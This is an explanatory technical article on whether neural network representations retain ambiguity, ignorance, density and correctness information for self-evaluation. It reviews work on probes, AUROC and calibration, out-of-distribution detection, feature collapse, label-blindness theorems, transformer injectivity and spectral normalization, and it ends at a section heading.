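# Do learned representations keep the uncertainty and density information that self-evaluation needs?

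## What self-evaluation needs and what a representation can hold

A neural network trained to predict turns each input into a representation, the vector of internal activations at some layer, and computes its prediction from that vector. For an input x, the representation is z = f(x) and the prediction is g(z). In an image classifier, z is usually the vector just before the final layer, and its entries are called features. In a language model, z is the hidden state, a vector that the network computes at every token (a word or piece of a word). The hidden state at the last token determines the probabilities of the next token.

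Self-evaluation is a model's estimate, from its own internal states, of whether its answer is right or whether it can answer at all. A program that passes doubtful X-rays to a radiologist depends on such an estimate, and so does a chatbot that replies "I don't know" to the right questions. The estimate is one more function of z, say h(z), and so it falls under a rule without exceptions: if f(x₁) = f(x₂), then h(f(x₁)) = h(f(x₂)), whatever h is. Two inputs that share a representation get the same self-evaluation. A bigger h does not help, and neither does training h for longer. (For the rule to hold, z has to include everything that h can read. If h also reads earlier layers, those count as part of z.)

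Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs maps a photograph of a fox to the vector of a typical dog. With only two labels, the classifier was bound to get the fox wrong. The more serious problem is that its self-evaluation will also be the same as for a typical dog. Researchers call this feature collapse, and nothing computed from z alone can undo it. A poor h is a much smaller problem, because we can train another. Self-evaluation therefore depends on whether training f for prediction, which rewards only what helps to predict the target, leaves the information h needs in z.

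### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the target y that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution p(y|x), as with the toss of a fair coin. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could remove it. A visitor who does not know which day the town collects its rubbish is ignorant in this sense, because any resident could tell them. Density, p(x), is how probable the input is under the training distribution. For a cashier, a ten-euro note has high density and a five-hundred-euro note has low density. Correctness is whether the model's own answer is right, however confident the model is.

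The density of a text does not determine how uncertain its continuation is or whether a model will get it right. The words "My favourite colour is" must be very common in any large collection of web text, so their density is high, but even the best prediction of the next word has to spread probability over blue, green, red and the other colours. "80,412,007 plus 1 equals" quite possibly appears in no training document, so its density is tiny, yet it is easy to complete. A model that had picked up the popular belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia would give the wrong answer to a common question that has only one right answer.

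*Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) made the same separation with images, sorting them by the classifier's confidence and by how typical they were of the training data. A golden retriever was typical and got a high-confidence label. A drawing that could pass for either a hog or a comic book was also typical, but got a low-confidence label. A toy hog got a high-confidence label although it was unlike anything in the training data. Among images with the same confidence, the classifier was less accurate on the less typical ones, so density carried information about errors that confidence did not. The researchers had estimated typicality from the network's own features, so those features had kept at least some information about how typical an image was.

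Whether uncertainty counts as ambiguity or ignorance depends on the model used to analyze it, so the line between them is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict how it lands. Whether more data could remove the uncertainty also depends on the kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it entirely.

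Researchers also use the term "epistemic uncertainty" inconsistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found it applied to different quantities, based on density, information or variance. The paper proposes measuring the reducible part of uncertainty by how much the entropy (roughly, the spread) of a model's prediction would fall with unlimited further data. By this measure, a rare input suggests reducible uncertainty but doesn't establish it. The long sum above is rare, but a model that has learned to add doesn't need more data to answer it.

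### Contained, used, available

Whether z retains one of these quantities depends on what "retain" means. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026), a philosophical paper on self-correction, distinguishes three senses. A system *contains* information if someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it. It *uses* information if that information affects which answers it reaches and which it keeps when challenged. Information is *available* to the system's self-assessment if it affects the system's judgements about whether its answers are justified.

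In principle, a language model's last-token state almost always contains all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer, the network design behind these models, almost surely gives different prompts different last-token states, both at the start and after any finite amount of training. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, some 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. They also reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from a small model's states at one layer. However, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that rounding the activations to 4 bits makes the states of some prompts identical. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem, and feature collapse remains a concern there.

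This result doesn't show that a realistic reader can get ambiguity, ignorance, density or correctness out of the state, which is what matters for self-evaluation. For a fixed model, the first three depend only on the input. So does correctness, if the question has one right answer and the model always gives its most probable reply. A state that identifies the input therefore determines all four, but so does the typed prompt, and nobody would look for the model's chance of error in the prompt's letters.

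Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned that thought into a definition. Their motivating case is an intercepted message in cipher. In Shannon's classical theory it carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To a reader who cannot, it is worth nothing. So fix a family V of permitted readers, for instance all linear ones, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss with which a reader in V can predict Y without seeing z, and H_V(Y|Z) the lowest with z in view. The usable information is the difference:

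I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Let Y be whether the model's answer is right, and suppose half the answers are right. Without z, the best prediction of Y has an average log loss of 1 bit. If the best linear reader of z picks the correct verdict 80% of the time, and gives its pick 80% probability each time, the loss falls to about 0.72 bits, so the usable information is 0.28 bits. The total information in z about Y could still be the full bit. In a more extreme case, suppose an answer is wrong exactly when two entries of z have opposite signs, all four sign combinations are equally common, and the sizes of the entries carry no further information. A small neural network could then recover the full bit from z, while a linear reader would recover none of it.

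Computation on x can increase the usable information about y, even though the data processing inequality prevents it from increasing the Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses decryption to explain why these two facts do not conflict: decrypting a message adds no new information but makes the existing information legible. Later layers of a network can likewise make density or the likelihood of error easier to extract, or scramble information that was easy to extract from an earlier layer. A claim that training "destroyed" some quantity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which reader can no longer extract it.

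Researchers usually read a property out of a frozen model's representations with a probe, a small classifier trained on those representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. The first problem is especially troublesome for self-evaluation. If a model makes most of its mistakes on chemistry questions, a probe that detects chemistry will appear to detect error.

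Even a sound probe shows only that the states contain the information in a form that this probe can read. The researcher trained the probe, and the model may have no similar way to read the information. In one experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one, against about 2% by chance, so in those trials the model did not use an answer that its states contained. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that probes could read the count from certain final-layer states, but swapping those states for others did not change the model's answer. Swapping middle-layer states did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

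Showing that a model uses its uncertainty information requires an intervention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations to alter its internal confidence and measured how often it declined to answer. Shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the intervention's effect on abstention. This is good evidence that confidence drives abstention, but it doesn't show whether that confidence is reliable enough to guide the decision.

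Availability is harder to establish. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations along some direction, then asked it to label a new sentence. The model learned to do this much better for some directions than for others, and fell well short of an ideal observer. The direction that it labelled most accurately separated moral from immoral behaviour, and a model could perhaps do that by judging the sentence, without access to its own state. Still, the shortfall on other directions suggests that a model can report only part of what its states contain.

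### Measuring self-evaluation

A test of self-evaluation needs questions, the model's answers, a label marking each answer right or wrong, and a score that should be higher for right answers. The score may come from a probe, from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer's tokens, or from stated confidence, where the model writes something like "85% sure". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. Stated numbers are also coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78% of them are one of three round values.

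The most common measure of such a score is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its confidence is 99, 98, 97, 96, 95 and 92% on the right answers, and 94, 93, 91 and 90% on the wrong ones. There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. But the average confidence is 94.5% and only 60% of the answers are right, so calibration is very poor. If the model's confidence were 60% on every answer, calibration would be perfect, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5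 because the score would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 60%.

Of the two failures, only bad ranking gives reason to suspect that information is missing. Rescaling the first model's numbers would fix it without adding any information about the questions. Even without rescaling, the model is useful for selective answering, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. With the threshold at 95%, it answers five questions, all correctly, and abstains on one it would have got right and four it would have got wrong.

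Real models are not that good. Yona and colleagues put the usual AUROC for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, and simulated what this means for a model that starts with 25% errors and abstains until only 5% remain. At an AUROC of 0.71 it has to throw away 52% of its right answers, and at 0.85 about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. Cacioli tested four open models on trivia questions and found that token probabilities removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. The most accurate model had the least informative confidence. (Four models are few, and the order of the models changed when Cacioli corrected the automatic marking.)

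AUROC has limitations too. An average over subjects can hide a total failure in one of them. One of the 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.71 overall and 0.89 on applied subjects, but 0.49 on natural science, which is no better than chance. AUROC also depends on how well the model does the task itself, so *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) cautions against treating a difference in AUROC between two models as a difference in self-knowledge. Many experiments, especially on images, use AUROC to measure how well a score separates ordinary inputs from out-of-distribution ones, which come from a different distribution than the training data. A score can detect these unfamiliar inputs well and still be poor at finding the model's mistakes on familiar ones.

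There are four competing views on how much of this information a trained network keeps. The first is that training for prediction inherently favours representations that discard whatever does not help predict the target, including density. The second accepts that the information is lost but attributes this to particular architectures, objectives and training schedules, which could be replaced. The third is that a network cannot predict well over a wide range of inputs without representing how uncertain the target is and how much it has yet to learn, so good prediction itself preserves the information. The fourth, which mainly concerns language models, is that they keep information about how familiar a subject is or how consistent their answers are, which often correlates with being right but is not knowledge of error.

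## The case that training for prediction discards density

The first view starts from a piece of bookkeeping. Suppose training scores a network by log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the true target. A predictor that reads the whole input x can at best bring this down to H(Y|X), the loss that comes from ambiguity alone. A predictor that reads only z can at best reach H(Y|Z). Because z is a function of x, the difference is a conditional mutual information:

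H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y|Z)

Given a representation z, the input x adds no information about y exactly when p(y|z) = p(y|x) for every input that occurs in training. A representation that keeps only p(y|x) therefore predicts y as well as the full input does. Statisticians call such a representation sufficient for y.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves a version of the identity for agents that predict how their environment will respond, and gives a case where the difference is not zero. A fair coin determines the first symbol, and the second symbol repeats it. A predictor whose memory drops the first symbol loses exactly one bit on the second, and further training can't recover that bit while the memory stays as it is. So training does penalize a network for dropping what the prediction needs. The trouble is that the prediction may not need density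 at all. Take three inputs:

| Input | Probability in training | p(y=1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.2 |

A network that gives each input its own vector can reach a loss of 0.593 bits. A network that maps A and B to the same vector can reach the same loss, because 0.9 is the right prediction for both. This second network keeps the information about ambiguity, since it still predicts 0.9 for A and B and 0.2 for C. But it loses the information about density, because A makes up half of the inputs and B one in a hundred, and no function of the shared vector can distinguish them.

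The merger can also hide how uncertain the estimate for B is. Of 1,000 training examples, about 500 will be A and about 10 will be B. Five hundred examples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.9 quite accurately, but ten examples, nine of them with y=1, would be unsurprising even if the true probability were 0.8. A self-evaluation that uses only the shared vector can't assign more uncertainty to B than to A.

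Even a merger that raises the loss may raise it very little. If the network merges B with C instead, the best achievable loss goes from 0.593 to 0.609 bits. The loss on each appearance of B rises by about 1.6 bits, but B is so rare that the average barely changes. The rarer an input, the weaker the pressure to keep it apart from others, and for an input that never occurs in training there is no direct pressure at all. Self-evaluation matters most for these rare or unseen inputs. Suwandi qualifies the identity accordingly, noting that a representation that is sufficient on the training distribution need not be sufficient anywhere else.

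### Image classifiers and unfamiliar inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the many out-of-distribution detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is between its labels. Li and colleagues argue that we can't tell from either quantity whether the input came from a different distribution. They say that adjusting the scoring rule won't fix this, because a network trained only to separate trucks from cars need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

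Their simplest demonstration used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on only planes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Then they showed it dogs and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class centre, scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction. The AUROC for telling dogs from the familiar classes was 0.537, barely above chance. In a plot of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Presumably the network had learned something like "furry animal", which was enough to separate cats from planes and trucks.

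Distance is only one way to use features, though, and perhaps a poor one. To find out how much better another method could do, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained an "oracle" for each. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so unlike any detector in real use, it had seen examples of what it was supposed to detect. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups on the harder test sets. The researchers call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error, meaning one that no feature-based method can remove.

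"Irreducible" is too strong. The oracle was linear and used only the features just before the final layer, so its failures show only that those features did not hold the signal in a linearly usable form. A more flexible oracle, or a linear one with access to earlier layers, might have found more. Still, the oracle is a much better test than the distance alone, and its failures are evidence that a simple h on the last layer will not be enough.

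In the same experiment, the detector also made errors because it failed to use information that the features did hold. For each unfamiliar dataset, the researchers ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on familiar and unfamiliar features together. They then kept whichever number of directions gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two vision transformers (image networks with the same basic design as language models) it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions depended on the kind of unfamiliar input, so no one can choose them in advance without knowing what kind will arrive. In one of the transformers, the directions that worked best for new ImageNet-like objects made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants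 and animals.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same gap in documents, text and images. Balachandran switched off random parts of a transformer and recorded how its final representation moved, using 77 numbers per input. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on inputs labelled familiar or unfamiliar separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted to familiar data alone closed the gap. For example, when the unfamiliar class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, these detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier trained with labels scored 0.88.

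Balachandran also shows that a detector can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the features. One detector scored 0.326, far below chance, on a class of office memos because the model had trained on memos and the detector correctly classified them as familiar. Retraining the model without memos raised the score to 0.911.

Detectors that use the classifier's output fail in another way, as the three-input example predicts. The output keeps information about an input's ambiguity, which is different from its density. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give, even though the photographs are familiar. Li and colleagues found that output-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also often very confident about close-ups of striped surfaces, which belong to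 no ImageNet class. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, a confidence threshold that let through 95% of familiar images also let through 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

They report a similar result for text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag as unfamiliar about 95% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, which was based on image captions. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because the caption pairs pose the same kind of question, and a model that can answer them doesn't need to flag them. A test for unfamiliar inputs can count this as a failure even if the model has kept all the information that self-evaluation needs.

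### Scale, ensembles and practice with outliers

Broader training should help if narrow training is to blame, and to some extent it does. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. But the features that separate new classes from old ones emerged slowly with scale. The largest model they tested for this, the vision transformer ViT-G/14, trained on internet-scale data with a method called DINOv2, still had more than 5% irreducible error on new ImageNet-like classes. Some of the sharpest improvements were also less impressive than they looked, because those models' earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the supposedly new classes were taken.

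An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement is used to measure ignorance. Li and colleagues object that it measures ignorance about the labels. With enough photographs of planes, cats and trucks, the networks will agree on how to classify those three, but dogs will be as unfamiliar as before. To illustrate this with a related method, they kept one network's features fixed and computed a probability distribution over the weights of a final layer that classified planes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection of unfamiliar images got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary classifier.

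This may not carry over to full ensembles. With fixed features, enough data determines the final layer, which leaves only one possible prediction for every image, familiar or not. Networks that each learn their own features can make the same predictions for every plane, cat and truck but different ones for a dog, because the data don't determine their predictions for dogs. The objection would apply if the networks all merged dogs with cats in the same way, which is plausible for networks of the same design but does not follow from the argument.

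Outlier exposure also trains the network on images from outside its classes, teaching it to spread its probability evenly over all labels for those images. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outside images. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy photographs, because the network had learned to give low confidence to too wide a range of images. Adding an "other" class had a similar limit. A network trained on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers put bottles and cans under "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

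All of these remedies train the network to keep certain inputs apart, and they mostly help with inputs close to those, as we would expect from the sufficiency argument. None of them limits merging in general, although some networks are designed to do so.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning might keep more density information because the network learns from the images themselves, without labels that sort them into three or ten categories. The network solves a task made from the data, such as recognizing that two altered copies come from the same photograph (the method called SimCLR) or working out how far an image has been rotated.

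Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, answer with a theorem about what they call label blindness. Let the input consist of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and let the training task y₁ depend only on x₁. Let z be sufficient for that task and minimize

L = I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y₁)

The first term is the total information z contains about the input, and the second is its information about the task, weighted by β. At the minimum, I(X₂;Z) = 0, so z contains no information about x₂. Any such information would increase the first term without increasing the second. If the categories that matter later depend on x₂, a detector that uses z can't distinguish a new category from an old one. Selecting the training images by category doesn't help either, because selection on x₂ gives no information about x₁.

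Real tasks are rarely exactly independent of the categories, so Yang and colleagues extend the result with Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate when information is limited. With two equally likely categories and only 0.1 bits of information about which is correct, any classifier must be wrong at least 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test the prediction, they needed unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. Ordinary benchmarks often pair datasets that differ in obvious ways, so a detector can succeed without any information about the categories. They instead removed a random quarter of the classes from each dataset, trained on the rest, and tested whether a detector could spot images from the removed classes. They call this adjacent OOD detection. The datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models, and 101 kinds of food. The AUROC values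 below are averages over three random splits.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, confidence | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| SimCLR features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Rotation features, Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned images | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

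Most of the methods without labels performed close to guessing. A map of which pixels influenced the SimCLR network on faces showed little response around the eyebrows and mouth, where expressions are visible. CLIPN was an exception on cars and food, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its training captions, many of which named the make and model of a car. It failed on faces, where the captions used words like "angry" differently (one "angry" picture showed a fist). SimCLR did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look more different from each other.

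The pattern fits the theory, but the detectors for the self-supervised features measured distances, and the work on oracles shows that a distance can miss a signal that a trained reader would find. The AUROC of 0.53 on cars could therefore mean either that the features contain no information about car models or that they contain some in directions that had too little effect on the distance. The theorem covers only the first case.

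Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, applied the argument to training with labels. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another, so under the same kind of loss a minimal representation drops that information. In their experiments, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour detector on pretrained DINOv2 features, which had not been restricted to one domain, accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains, compared with 38.9% for a fine-tuned ResNet. The order reversed on new classes within the same domain, where the pretrained features accepted 79.7% and the ResNet 61.8%, so each network was worse at the kind of distinction its training had not required.

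How much a network can discard without doing worse at its task thus depends on how varied the task is. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) develops this argument for classifiers trained on a single domain and relates it to neural collapse, the late stage of training at which all examples of a class share nearly one feature vector. At that extreme, the features of a ten-class network vary in only nine directions, however many features there are, and a change that would reveal a new domain doesn't affect them. The paper treats CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as controls because their classes come from such different scenes that cues to the domain overlap with cues to the class, so a network can't discard the domain without losing some of the information it needs to classify.

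### The claim that a transformer cannot register ignorance

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) defend a much stronger version of the first view for language models in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply to researchers at OpenAI who had argued that models make things up because benchmarks punish "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. That diagnosis assumes that a model has some internal sign of not knowing, which better incentives would teach it to use. Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that there is one, writing that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate" for a transformer.

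They argue that a language model learns which words go together, and that its internal space reflects these associations and nothing about the world. Where the training text was plentiful, the associations are strong and the continuation is usually true. For a question about an obscure scholar, the associations are weak. In their view, the network has no separate state for "there is no such fact", only a weaker signal about what comes next. Since it must produce some next token, it produces one that fits the pattern. On this account, a model can learn to write "I don't know", but only as another phrase that suits certain contexts.

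The evidence offered for this claim is an experiment with the Licensing Oracle, a program outside the model that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. It let no false answers through on questions about philosophers and American rivers. But any reliable lookup would do the same, whatever the model's hidden states contained. The experiment shows that an external check can work, but it doesn't rule out an internal one, because nobody examined the hidden states.

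Ackermann and Emanuilov also undermine their conclusion by accepting that token probabilities reflect how dense the training text was around a given pattern. If so, the model keeps some density information, and the dispute is over whether that information counts as knowledge of ignorance. Their doubt is reasonable, since density alone is an unreliable guide to error. But that objection belongs to the fourth view, and it presupposes that some of the density information survived.

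Everything a trained network does is learned, including the phrase it uses to decline a question, so what matters is which internal state triggers the phrase. When Kumaran and colleagues directly changed a model's internal confidence, the model changed how often it declined to answer. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that declining is a habit triggered by wording alone. Probes that predict errors from hidden states also count against that claim.

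### A loss that permits merging does not force it

In the three-input example, a network can reach 0.593 bits whether it merges A and B or keeps them apart. The log loss therefore favors neither network, and we can't tell from the sufficiency argument alone which one training will produce.

The theorems about label blindness and domain features conclude that information will be dropped, rather than only that it could be, because their loss penalizes I(X;Z), the total information kept about the input. Keeping A, B and C apart requires 1.07 bits, while merging A and B reduces this to 1.00 without losing any information about y, so minimizing that loss requires the merger. Ordinary training has no such term. Yang and colleagues hold that deep networks generally compress in this way, but *Domain Feature Collapse* concedes that full compression may not happen in practice, for example in networks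 with far more parameters than they need. The conclusion that ordinary training will drop the information therefore rests on an assumption that it compresses this way, which can be checked.

For language models, the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues settles the strict form of the question. The proof that different prompts almost surely get different last-token states has three parts:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's parameters, θ. It is built from smooth operations, and for a function of this kind there are only two options. Either it is zero for every θ, or the values of θ at which it is zero form a set of zero volume, as a curve does on a sheet of paper.
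2. It isn't zero for every θ, because one can write down parameters that separate the two prompts. If they first differ at some position, it is enough to make the last token attend almost entirely to that position and copy what is there. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore miss the exceptional set with probability one.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training consequently never moves the parameters into the exceptional set, except with probability zero.

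The proof assumes a limit on prompt length, smooth activation functions and exact real-number arithmetic. It doesn't rule out collisions created deliberately. If someone gives two tokens exactly the same initial vector, prompts that differ only in those tokens will collide. In the search for identical states, the distances were well above zero. The two closest last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. The researchers then appended every possible token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collision.

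This shows that next-token training doesn't have to erase density in the strict sense. If z identifies the prompt, then I(X₂;Z) can't be zero for any part of the prompt that varies, so a transformer's last-token state is not the minimal representation that the label-blindness theorem describes. Inputs with the same representation still get the same self-evaluation, but different prompts almost never share a representation. Training also doesn't seem to push the representations of different prompts closer together. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* followed a small GPT-2 model through training from scratch and found no steady change in how well its states separated different prompts, after adjusting for overall scale.

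The proof does not apply to images, because it depends on there being a finite number of prompts, and pixel values are, for practical purposes, continuous. A ResNet-50 turns about 150,000 pixel values into 2,048 features, and a continuous map from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one must send some different points to the same place. This theorem does not rule out that an image of a dog and an image of a cat get the same features.

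Even for text, the theorem does not refute the claim about usable information. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing", which is correct in Shannon's sense but of little help to a reader with limited computational resources. Their algorithm for reconstructing prompts shows the difference. It works through the text from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens until the result matches the recorded state, so it needs the states at every position. The theorem guarantees that the last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) defines a model as invertible only if someone can actually find the inverse.

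Even when two prompts produce different states, those states can be so close that a simple probe can't distinguish them or a little noise hides the difference. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports that for the hardest pairs of prompts, the distance between states shrinks relative to the difference between the prompts as the text gets longer.

The theorem also holds for a network with random weights that has never seen any text. Its last-token states identify every prompt just as a trained model's do, but it has not learned which prompts are common or which questions it will get wrong. A reader could work out the density from such a state only by recovering the prompt and using its own knowledge of how often people write such prompts. If a simple h can read density or likely error from a trained model's states, that is because training put them in a readable form, and injectivity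 has no bearing on whether it did.

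## The case that the loss comes from training choices and can be prevented

On the second view, whether a network merges a rare input with a common one depends not just on the prediction loss but on choices that engineers could make differently. These are the exact objective, the architecture, the training data and the layer that the self-evaluation reads. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers have spent years trying to prevent feature collapse, such as a network giving a fox the features of a dog, and measuring whether preventing it helps.

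### An objective that rewards collapse

Deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network, is the clearest case of a training choice that causes collapse. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, and its uncertainty grows as the new input gets further from all of them. Distances between raw images mean little, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every value. The network therefore turns each image into features first, and the Gaussian process measures distances between those. In practice, the resulting uncertainty was unreliable. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the training objective.

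That objective combines a term that rewards fitting the labels with a penalty, log|K + σ²I|, where K lists the similarity of every pair of training inputs, computed from their features, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Once training has converged, the first term is about −N/2 for N examples, so only the penalty is left to reduce. Suppose there are two training inputs and σ² is 0.1. If their features are far apart, their similarity is 0, the determinant is 1.1² = 1.21, and its logarithm is 0.19. If they share the same features, their similarity is 1, the determinant is 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, and its logarithm is −1.56. Merging the features therefore improves this objective, whereas it made no difference to the log loss in the three-input example.

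The penalty involves only training inputs, but a map that squeezes those together tends to squeeze other inputs in with them. In a toy problem with two clusters of points in a plane, the unconstrained network flattened the whole plane onto a line and mapped a point far from both clusters onto one of them.

One deep kernel method trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could not tell them from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). Its AUROC was 0.498, about the same as guessing. With a network designed to prevent collapse, the AUROC was 0.959. The networks also differed in architecture, which may explain part of the gap. The first was a VGG-19, an older design, and the second was a Wide ResNet. However, a different deep kernel method reached 0.876 with the VGG-19, so the older design did not by itself rule out detection.

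### A condition on distances

The network that prevented collapse was built to satisfy, at least roughly, a two-sided condition on distances, which mathematicians call bi-Lipschitz:

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L₂·d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. If two inputs have the same features, the middle term is zero, and the left inequality then requires the inputs to be identical. A network that meets the condition for every pair of inputs therefore has no feature collapse. The right inequality keeps small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features, because that sensitivity would make the network generalize badly.

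The usual way to approximate this combines residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual block outputs x + r(x), where x is its input and r is the function its layers compute. If r multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most c, with c below 1, then by the triangle inequality the distance between the block's outputs is between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the original distance. With c = 0.5, for example, a block can't bring two inputs closer than half their original distance. Spectral normalization keeps c small by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Without the residual connection, limiting the stretch would give only the upper bound, and the block could still send every input to the same point.

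The condition holds only loosely in real networks. The bounds multiply from block to block, so after ten blocks with c = 0.5, two inputs could be a thousand times closer than they started. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales features, can also break the limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that in trained ResNets it stretched some features by a factor of up to about 12, so they normalized that step as well. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but their Wide ResNet outputs 640 features, so the network must map some different pixel arrays to the same features. The hope is that it does this only to arrays it will never receive as input. Reversible networks avoid the problem by never reducing the number of dimensions, but they need much more memory and are hard to train.

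Keeping inputs apart also doesn't help if the part of the model that uses the features discards the difference. SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), a 2020 method, uses the same constraint but replaces the exact Gaussian process with an approximation that has a fixed number of parameters. In a one-dimensional example with a gap in the training data, its uncertainty inside the gap was wide after 1,000 examples. After a million examples, all outside the gap, its uncertainty was as narrow inside the gap as outside it. DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), proposed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses a different approximation and stayed uncertain in the gap. Li and colleagues saw the same narrowing when they added data to a final layer on fixed features, and took it as a sign that such methods measure the wrong thing. DUE's result suggests that the approximation causes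 at least part of the problem.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

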